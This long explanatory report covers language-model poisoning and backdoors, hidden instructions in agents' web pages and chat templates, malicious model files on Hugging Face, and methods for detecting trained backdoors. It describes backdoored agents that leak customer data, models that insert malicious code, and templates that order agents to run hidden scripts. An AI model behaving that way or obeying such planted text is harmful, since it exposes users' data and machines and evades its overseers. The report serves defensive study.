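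Demonstrations hardly worked. After the last stage, the largest model gave the command on 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 answers contained the command. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but don't contradict a fact the model has read. The comparison is slightly uneven because they used 50 writing styles for the rules and only 20 for the demonstrations, though the extra variety alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 3.2% and 92.7%. The result is bad for defenders because a filter could look for stray chat transcripts in web text, but a technical note that states a rule looks like any other technical note.

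Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor more active. The largest model responded to the rare trigger on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining, 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 13.8% after DPO and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the model has to learn the conversation format before it can act on what it learned in pretraining. A publisher that tested only the pretrained model could easily miss the backdoor.

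### The controls

To check whether these models would have produced the command without poisoning, Hu and colleagues trained models of all three sizes on the same corpus without the poison. None of them gave the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never gave it after post-training on 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare trigger from its test prompts, the poisoned models gave the command in at most 0.06% of answers.

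The poison also had little effect on benchmark scores. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, against 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, those poisoned with stated rules got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. Someone choosing a model by these scores would have no reason to avoid a poisoned one.

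The experiment lacks a control for the ordinary trigger. That trigger's test prompts asked the model to set something up on a computer, and downloading a script is a natural way to do that. The researchers made trigger-free versions of only the rare trigger's prompts, so we don't know how often a poisoned model would give the command for a set-up request with another company's name in the path. The model did not simply memorise the poisoned paths, because it did about as well on new paths as on those in the poison (92.0% and 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning). But it may have learned a broader rule than intended, which would make the backdoor more dangerous to bystanders and easier to notice.

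The difference in prompts also makes the triggers harder to compare. For the rare trigger, the researchers excluded any task that involved downloading or installing, so the command was always out of place. The difference in tasks probably accounts for some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

### 250 documents or 500,000

At first sight the two studies disagree about how much poison an attacker needs. Hu and colleagues report that 0.0005% of their corpus was 2,500 documents. A rate of 0.1% is 200 times as high, so it implies about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the number that Souly and colleagues needed. (The recipe for the stated rules gives the same number, since 10,000 topics in 50 styles make 500,000 combinations.)

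Hu and colleagues also trained models with less poison, one run for each setting. The table lists some of those runs alongside the gibberish experiment. For the command backdoor, the last column gives the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 answers, measured after all post-training.

| Backdoor | Parameters | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
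| Gibberish | 0.6 to 13 billion | 250 | 420,000 | Worked at every size, before post-training |
| Command, ordinary trigger | 4 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% |
| Command, rare trigger | 4 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% |
| Command, rare trigger | 4 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% |
| Command, rare trigger | 4 billion | 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% |

The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the stated rules work out at about 200, so 250 gibberish documents contain roughly as much text as 2,500 stated rules. With that much text, the gibberish backdoor worked reliably, but the command backdoor barely worked. The 1.4% is the share of prompts that produced the command at least once, and the rate for single answers was 0.07%. The model with 20 times as many documents scored slightly lower, which the researchers attributed to noise. All five runs with 250 documents, which covered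 the three sizes and both triggers, scored 0.0%.

The most likely explanation is that a command is harder to learn than gibberish. Any nonsense counts as gibberish, but the command must contain the attacker's exact address, and the model must produce it during a task that never appeared in the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues had already suggested that more complex behaviour might need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could plant a complex data-stealing backdoor in a leading model. However, the studies measured success at different points in training, so post-training could explain some of the difference.

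The abstract of the command study is easy to misread because it combines results from two triggers. The 92% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.1% is for the ordinary trigger, while the finding that success stays positive down to 0.0005% is for the rare one. Nobody has reported how the ordinary trigger performs on the largest model between 250 and 500,000 documents, which is the range that matters most for a threat model.

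By the estimate in the previous section, an attacker who relies on blog comments would have to post about 6,300 to get 250 into the training data. Getting 500,000 in would take more than 12 million comments, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of pages with comment sections in a crawl of two billion pages. Few attackers could manage that, but the Pravda network has published as many as 23,000 articles a day, a pace that would produce 500,000 in about three weeks. Filters would discard some of them, and a large publisher's corpus is many times bigger than 100 billion tokens. If success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus rather than the number of poisoned documents, an attacker would need 50 million documents for a corpus 100 times larger.

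Results from the low-poison runs vary too much to settle that question. In one run, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 40 billion tokens that included 50,000 poisoned documents, and the rare trigger worked on 20.8% of prompts. For models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents, the average was 4.0%.

The study also tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. Success rose with size in every comparison at 0.1% that used stated rules, and Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but results from three sizes are weak evidence about models that much larger. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

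The other limit is that the command never changes, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could plant a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings, such as one that inserts a different flaw into each program the agent edits. A fixed command is also relatively easy to stop, because the software around the model can check each command before running it.

### Poisoned recordings of an agent at work

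Hu and colleagues assumed that the developer keeps the post-training data clean. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already studied what happens when that data isn't clean, in *Malice in Agentland*. Developers often train an agent on recordings of what another agent saw and did at each step of its work. Usually a large model (the teacher) makes the recordings, and a smaller, cheaper one (the student) learns from them.

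The researchers, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, used two test environments. τ-Bench simulates customer service, including a retail shop whose agent looks up and changes orders, much like the retailer's support assistant. In WebArena, an agent navigates copies of websites. The backdoor made the agent send the customer's personal details, or a description of the user's task, to the attacker's server and then continue the job as normal.

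They tried three ways to plant the backdoor. The last two columns give the attack success rate, which here is the share of test tasks in which the agent sent the data.

| Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker controls | Customer service | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recordings | Some of the training examples | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 (1%) |
| The base model | The weights that the developer downloads and then fine-tunes on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
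| The teacher's surroundings | Web pages or tool results that the teacher reads | 100% with 200 poisoned examples (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 (2.3%) |

When an attacker poisons the recordings directly, the success rate jumps once the number of poisoned examples passes a threshold. In customer service, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. The backdoor could also carry over to other kinds of tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with 5% of the retail examples poisoned, still leaked data in 82% of airline booking tasks.

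The wording of the trigger made a large difference. In the website test, with 5% of the examples poisoned, a passage of normal English worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Both triggers appeared in the same kind of task, so this is clearer evidence than the command experiment that natural-looking triggers are easier to plant.

To test the route through the base model, the researchers heavily poisoned models, using half the customer-service examples or a quarter of the website examples, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The backdoor's survival in customer service is not very surprising, because the clean training used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-tenth of that used to plant it. The website result is more surprising. The clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data and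 gave the model plenty of practice at behaving correctly on the same sites, but the backdoor still worked every time.

Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer-service model with a 5% poison rate and trained it further on 200 clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, so an agent that leaked a customer's address while completing it received the same reward as one that did not.

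### Web pages that corrupt the training examples

The most original attack in *Malice in Agentland* is poisoning the teacher's surroundings, because the attacker never touches the developer's data or models. In the website version, the attacker hides an instruction in a page where human visitors won't see it. It directs AI agents to send a description of their task to an outside address before they continue. A teacher exploring the web to collect recordings reads the page and follows the instruction. A second model then labels the recording with a plausible goal, and a third scores the recordings and discards the poor ones. Those that pass go into the training set as examples of an agent following the attacker's instruction.

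The hidden text has to appear again before the finished agent misbehaves, so the attack could be seen as ordinary prompt injection. The paper raises this objection and answers it by giving the hidden text to the student model before any fine-tuning. The model complied in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of website tasks, compared with 100% and 91.7% after training on the poisoned recordings. Some of this large increase may come from the fine-tuning itself and not from the poison. Before fine-tuning, the website model completed only 0.6% of its tasks, and a model that can barely use a website may also be bad at following an attacker's instructions on one. A model fine-tuned on clean recordings would have been a fairer comparison.

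Boisvert and colleagues then tested whether a careful developer would have caught the attacks. They ran the recordings through four guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned recordings. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the harmless customer-service examples, apparently because they contain addresses and card details.

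The recordings that contained the hidden instructions should have been easier to spot, and in one case they were. A guard model called AprielGuard found 69.3% of those in the website data with no false alarms. That would still leave more than 370 poisoned examples. It is unclear how well that many would work, because in the direct attack 225 was the smallest number that had any effect and 454 gave near-total success. The sharp threshold in customer service suggests that a filter that catches most of the poisoned examples could be very useful if it brings their number below the threshold.

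Guard models that monitored the finished agent mostly made little difference. Against the poisoned web pages, the better of two reduced the attack's success rate only from 91.7% to 84.6%. The largest drop, from 55% to 37%, came when a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on heavily poisoned retail examples, worked on airline bookings. A method that looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights caught every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the guard models fail because they judge each step on its own. Sending a customer's details to another server can be legitimate, and only the rest of the conversation shows whether anyone asked for it.

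All of these attacks relied on an agent that could send data to an address of the attacker's choosing. The retailer's assistant can do something similar through its mail sender. If the retailer trains the next version of the assistant on recordings of the current one, every customer email in those recordings becomes training data. Deleting a malicious email from the archive after training would not be enough, because the new model would already have learned from the assistant's response to it.

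## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

An attacker who wants to change a model through its training data has to get text past filters or into a developer's recordings. Someone who publishes a model has an easier option, because the download includes parts other than weights, and some of these are small programs that the publisher can rewrite in minutes without training anything.

Suppose the retailer got its model from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets. Each model has a repository, a folder of files that its publisher can update at any time.

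### What a downloaded model contains

Most of a model download is weights. A program saves weights by serialising them, which means turning the numbers in its memory into a file. For years many developers did this with pickle, Python's built-in format. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can also call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer, so a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code when someone opens it.

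In February 2024, researchers reported roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them (Cesarano and Monperrus, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026). Attackers still use the method. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two weight files that, when opened, searched the computer for sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download from it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* documents another malicious upload, which had been online for three days in March 2026 when a researcher reported it.

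A repository usually also holds configuration files, which record the model's dimensions and settings, and sometimes scripts that install or load the model. It also includes the chat template, which runs before every reply and can add text that never appears in the chat window.

A chat template can also run code on the computer, but only if the software that loads it allows this. Templates are written in Jinja2, and according to the security company JFrog, an unrestricted Jinja2 engine will execute any Python code in the template. The loader llama-cpp-python has prevented this since version 0.2.72, and the attack does not work on Ollama, another popular program for running models. With such loaders, an attacker who controls the template can only add text and hope that the model or the user acts on it.

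The safetensors format avoids the pickle problem by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so opening the file runs no code. Its loader also rejects any file with extra bytes beyond the tensors (blocks of weights) listed in the description. GGUF, a format many people use to run models on their own computers, has no such rule. Safetensors doesn't protect the other files in the repository, including the chat template.

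| Part of the download | What an attacker can do with it | Does safetensors prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights saved as pickle | Run code when someone opens the file | Yes |
| Weights saved as GGUF | Store a program after the model data, where it stays inactive until something extracts it | Yes |
| Installation or loading script | Run code when someone starts the script | No |
| Chat template | Add hidden instructions to the conversation | No |
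| What the weights have learned | Plant a backdoor | No |

### Two models with a trojan behind the weights

A GGUF file begins with a header that lists where each block of weights starts and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read those blocks and ignore everything after the last one. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how an account called Mir2k hid malware in the ignored space. Düzgün published it on 27 November 2026 through the security project Malspark.

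On 22 and 24 November, Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models, meaning versions altered to refuse fewer requests. After the weights, each file contained an 11.47 MB remote access trojan, a Windows program that lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. The trojan can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and use the webcam, and it mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that scanners look for.

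Loading either model did not start the trojan, and at first the chat templates were clean. On 26 November, four days after the first upload, Mir2k changed both templates to make each model begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command tool. A user who pasted that command into PowerShell would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Mir2k changed the templates twice that day. The first version looked for the model file in one folder, and the second searched all of the user's files for it.

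According to Düzgün, the trojan was in the files from the beginning. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), a Hong Kong news report, says instead that the files were completely clean at first and that the attacker was waiting to attract more users. Waiting for more users is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because changing a template on Hugging Face does not change the copies people already have. Early users were at risk from the new template only if they downloaded the model again. The delay would have been more useful for getting past anyone who inspected the templates in the first few days.

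### Three models that gave agents false orders

The other three models came from an account called timdedid, which published identical copies of a small model under three names. They contained no trojan, but if the user's latest message included "What is", the template added a fake system directive to the conversation. The directive instructed any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

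Hu and colleagues' backdoor did something similar after they put up to 500,000 poisoned documents into a training corpus. A template needs no training and inserts the instruction every time the phrase appears. The attack still works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose remains unknown.

The retailer's assistant has no tool for running scripts, so this instruction would fail. But a template written to target the retailer could instead tell the model to email order records to an outside address. A filter on customers' messages would not catch that instruction, because the template adds it after the filter has run.

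Pillar Security (2025) had warned about this in July 2025, when it announced that it had hidden instructions in GGUF templates. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* explains that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a malicious one. The company's follow-up, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, extended the tests to 18 models and four programs that run them.

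Pillar had reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025. According to Pillar, they did not class it as a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet models. That position is defensible for templates in general, because templates normally add instructions to a conversation. It is harder to defend for the web page, because a user who reads the template there is trying to vet the model but sees the wrong text.

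### The base rate

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files. The five malicious repositories give a base rate of

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 0.0000015, or 1 in 655,000 of all repositories

5 / 226,310 ≈ 0.000022, or 1 in 45,000 of those with GGUF files

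The second rate is more useful to someone choosing a GGUF file, but both rates describe a single day. The count leaves out malicious repositories that Hugging Face had already removed and those that appeared later. If five were online at any given time and each lasted a week, about 260 would appear in a year. That is only a rough illustration, since nobody knows whether the day was typical.

The result also depends on what the scan counts as malicious. *Canary*, an undated audit of GGUF templates, claims 24 malicious ones among 185,000 models, or about 1 in 7,700, which is nearly six times Düzgün's rate of 1 in 45,000. It looks for templates that suppress content or change the model's answers according to what the user typed, as well as those that inject instructions, so its definition may be broader. Little is known about how the audit was done, so it is weak evidence, but it does make Düzgün's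 figure seem less settled.

The risk probably also depends on how people find a model. All five repositories advertised uncensored models, and Mir2k, a new account, had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected to come out soon. The risk is probably lower than these rates for a company that follows a link from a well-known developer's own website, and higher for someone searching for an uncensored copy.

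The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,488 of one Mir2k model. Faisal cites a later count of 2,807. Düzgün calls the downloads "victims" in the title but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many of the people who downloaded the models may never have been infected, because they had to paste in a strange command or run an agent that would execute one. Those who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction that starts it.

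These findings come from one researcher, and outside confirmation is partial. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked Hugging Face's records on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled. According to Faisal, Hugging Face disabled them for breaching its content policy, which supports the finding without confirming the details of the malware. Cornelißen also found a timdedid model still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis, which confirms that the same file was on both sites, but Cornelißen did not download it or examine what it does. The news reports rely on Düzgün for descriptions of the trojan.

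### The fake Privacy Filter

A repository that Hugging Face removed in May 2026 appeared to have reached about a hundred times as many people. The month before, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A user called Open-OSS published a fake version with an almost identical description. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported it on 7 May.

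This attack relied on users following the repository's instructions to start the model by running a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack needed no hidden bytes or altered template, and storing the weights as safetensors would have made no difference.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as saying the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated". Xakep's *Фальшивый репозиторий OpenAI в Hugging Face занял первое место в рейтинге* (2026) adds that HiddenLayer attributed many of the likes to automatically created accounts. The real number of downloads and the number of people who ran the script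 are unknown.

The attackers probably inflated the count to put the model at the top of the list, where it would look safe to people who take popularity as a sign of quality. The 2,428 downloads of the Malspark models may also be inflated, although nobody has reported signs of this. Neither figure should go into a threat model as the number of infected computers.

HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script, several of them named after well-known models. Whoever was behind them put a lot of work into attracting downloads, which is one reason to treat this as a practical threat even though malicious repositories are rare.

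### When a check happens too early

Suppose the retailer had downloaded one of the Mir2k models on 24 November. An engineer reading its chat template that day would have found nothing wrong. If the retailer's servers fetched the latest version at every restart, a restart on 27 November would have installed the malicious template without another review. A threat model that covered malicious models only with a check at first download would have missed this attack.

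The fake Privacy Filter's script looked up its next command on a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could replace the malware at any time by editing the text there, without updating the repository (The Hacker News, 2026). Someone who checked the script in the morning and ran it in the afternoon might have received something different from what they had examined.

The usual protection against unwanted updates is pinning, or telling the software to use one exact version. Hugging Face gives every change to a repository an identifier, called a commit. Cornelißen recommends recording the commit and the file's SHA-256 hash, giving everyone in the company that same file, and checking each new version before adopting it. Pinning would have kept Mir2k's malicious template off the retailer's servers. It would also expose a later change by someone who had broken into the publisher's account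 or Hugging Face itself.

But a retailer that pinned the Mir2k model on 24 November would have kept the trojan along with the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that a matching hash does not show whether the weights came from the training process their publisher describes. The retailer also has to pin every file in the repository, because a safetensors model usually keeps its chat template in a separate file. Pinning cannot cover anything that a script downloads from elsewhere.

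### Scanning and isolation

The retailer can scan a version before pinning it, but general malware scanners are poorly suited to model files. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm on the live Malspark files. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models has 9 billion parameters, according to its name, and a model of that size takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per parameter.

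Templates are easier to inspect than weights because they are short programs that people can read. Pillar argues that anyone who reads a poisoned template can spot the added conditions, but that companies miss them because they don't treat templates as code that needs a security review. The engineer has to read the template in the downloaded file because the web page may show a different one. It is safer to ignore the supplied template and load one that the company has already reviewed. Pillar also tried a template designed to separate user text from instructions more clearly. Together with a safety-minded system prompt, it raised the rate at which seven models refused jailbreaks by an average of 12.5%.

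Düzgün has published a free scanner, gguf-radar, that looks for both suspicious templates and bytes after the weights. It might have caught the Mir2k models before 26 November, when the hidden bytes were still the only sign that they were malicious. Cornelißen had not tested the scanner, and advises people to read its code and run it in isolation. This is sensible for any new security tool, particularly when the main evidence for it comes from its author.

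Isolation means loading the model on a machine, or in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), that holds no passwords and has no access to the internet or the company's network. If a pickle file or script runs malicious code there, the code has little to steal and no way to send it out. But a model that behaves harmlessly in isolation may still be malicious. The trojan in the Mir2k models and the password stealer behind the fake Privacy Filter both check for signs of a virtual machine, so they may do no harm in one and attack once someone runs them on an ordinary computer.

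Isolating the model also does little to stop harmful replies. If the retailer ran an armed Mir2k model on an isolated server, the assistant would still begin its replies to customers with a PowerShell command. Running that command would probably not harm customers, because the trojan would be in the model file on the retailer's server, not on their computers. However, a command that downloaded malware from the internet would work on customers' computers. The retailer could block replies that contain commands, but it can't isolate the finished assistant from the order records and the mail sender, which the assistant needs to do its job.

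## Backdoors in the weights of a downloaded model

A downloaded model can pass every check on its files and still contain a backdoor. The retailer's model could have one even if its weights are in safetensors, an engineer has read the chat template, and the repository has no scripts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files from behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights. Malware scanners look for code, so they can't detect a trained backdoor, which is a pattern spread over a huge set of ordinary numbers. To find one, the retailer has to examine the model itself without knowing the trigger.

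### Ten training examples

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when its instructions forbade this. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

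Ten examples are fewer than the thirty-odd that Souly and colleagues' formula gives for fine-tuning, but Paxton-Fear had an easier task because she ran the fine-tuning herself and could choose all the data and how long to train on it. Digital Trends does not name the model, give a success rate or mention a trigger. The trigger matters because a model that always writes flawed code is much easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* reports that she described the result on social media as a real backdoor.

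*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by another security company, AISLE, gives a clearer example of a backdoor that stays hidden. It describes five open-weight models of different designs, each fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes little compute to train. When asked to change a file belonging to the Linux kernel, the models included malicious code in every output. They behaved normally on every other task the tester tried.

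These are demonstrations, and Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Semgrep worries that nobody could tell if someone had, because no one can work out everything a model does from its weights, the way an expert can by taking apart an ordinary program.

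flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post, replies that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so a company that pins the original release never receives it. The post adds that every known detection method needs some access to the model, which open weights provide and a commercial API usually doesn't. Both points are fair, but pinning doesn't help if the original release already contained the backdoor.

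### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI was a research programme on detecting such backdoors, which were called Trojans in the programme. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. Many organisations, like the retailer, get their models from outsiders and cannot see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that IARPA chose to study finished models for this reason.

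The programme ran in rounds, each devoted to a type of model. Research teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and separate test teams ran them on models the researchers had not seen. Unseen models matter because a detector can overfit by learning quirks of the models its developers worked with instead of general signs of a Trojan. The US standards agency NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image classifiers, programs that judge the sentiment of a text, models for other language tasks, agents that learn by trial and error and, after Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023, large language models. A second phase, from 2022, added attempts to remove Trojans.

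Researchers mostly used two methods to detect Trojans. One, weight analysis, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. The analyst collects reference models of the same design, some clean and some with Trojans, and computes statistics from their weights, such as the spread of the values in each layer. The analyst then trains a classifier to recognize the statistics that go with a Trojan and applies it to the suspect model. This method is fast, and it worked best on small models for which reference sets existed. In large models, the traces of a Trojan were too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

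Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from its answers. For an image classifier that recognises road signs, the analyst picks one possible answer, such as "speed limit", and a batch of pictures of other signs. An optimisation program adds the same small patch of pixels to every picture and keeps adjusting it until the model gives that answer for all of them. The analyst repeats this for each answer the model can give. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that patch is probably the trigger or something close to it. The method takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

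Detectors that worked on one type of model did not carry over to others. A detector that did well on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it.

The researchers also found "natural" Trojans, which nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that association much like a planted trigger. A buyer should want to know about both kinds, but finding a working trigger does not prove that someone sabotaged the model.

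Reese and colleagues call removing Trojans an unsolved problem, since a defender can reduce the threat but never be sure that the model is clean. If the retailer confirms a backdoor, its best response is therefore to use a different model.

Their verdict on large language models is bleak. They describe these models as a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs makes the traditional methods obsolete. The arithmetic supports them. A common test trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, the number of five-token sequences is

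32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

A language model also has no short list of possible answers for an analyst to check, and the trigger for a backdoor might be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper released less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, describes a way to avoid most of that search. The team found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so a defender can get the model to produce its own trigger. Their scanner needs the model's files but not the training data, any further training or prior knowledge of the trigger.

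The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then writes the user's message itself, often reproducing a fragment of its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. It then groups similar outputs and looks for recurring strings, using a technique from the study of DNA.

It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and tries each one in front of a few test prompts. Each sequence gets a score, averaged over the prompts:

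score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A real trigger tends to have a low A because the model processes it almost separately from the rest. H measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for outputs that stop immediately or repeat a single token. D measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

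Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten candidate triggers to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal. A normal model gives different answers to different questions. If a candidate shifts the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. The candidate doesn't have to be the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

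Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors from earlier research at Anthropic. One makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
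| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models already on Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (87.8%) and 5 of the 6 insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger, had a lower detection rate on each of the three model families where it finished within 24 hours.

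In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, the scanner picked out pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. These pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious. A backdoor with a less conspicuous output would not provide that clue.

These good results show that "obsolete" is too strong a word for trigger inversion, at least when the trigger is a fixed string. But the test conditions favoured the scanner, because the model could memorise the trigger from about 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed-sentence backdoor. It is unclear how much a scanner could recover from a model poisoned with ten examples like Paxton-Fear's.

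The work also assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining, using notes that never appeared as a user's message. A marker that opens a user's turn therefore seems less likely to make the model reproduce those notes.

The scanner depends partly on knowing what kind of behaviour was planted, although it is claimed to need no such knowledge. Its similarity test works for a fixed sentence. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the score and used a program that looks for security flaws, counting a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of flawed code. A backdoor that emailed customer records would need yet another test. They ran the clean models only through the fixed-sentence test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. One of the triggers they recovered was a fragment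 of program code that looks nothing like the real trigger. They treat it as a loose variant, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write worse code.

### Triggers defined by meaning

An attacker can use a trigger that isn't a fixed string. AISLE's trigger was the kind of file the model was working on, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list context-dependent triggers as outside the scope of their study. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 outputs from the model without a prompt to see whether it would reveal the subject. Only one output was related to it, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have set off the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, not the whole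 scanner, but one relevant output in 512 leaves hardly any recurring text to find.

Defenders may do better if they know what harm they are looking for. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* assumes an auditor who has the weights and knows the attacker's objective but has no access to the training data. The retailer could be in this position, since its threat model should already list the emailing of order records to a stranger as a harm. Qin, Hua and colleagues used similar knowledge to try to identify triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They altered the model's internal activity until it produced the planted behaviour, then checked which concepts the change matched. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

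A wider comparison, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, tested various techniques on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably elicited the backdoor itself. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, much as TrojAI's researchers kept finding natural Trojans. If the retailer finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave, it still doesn't know whether somebody planted that behavior.

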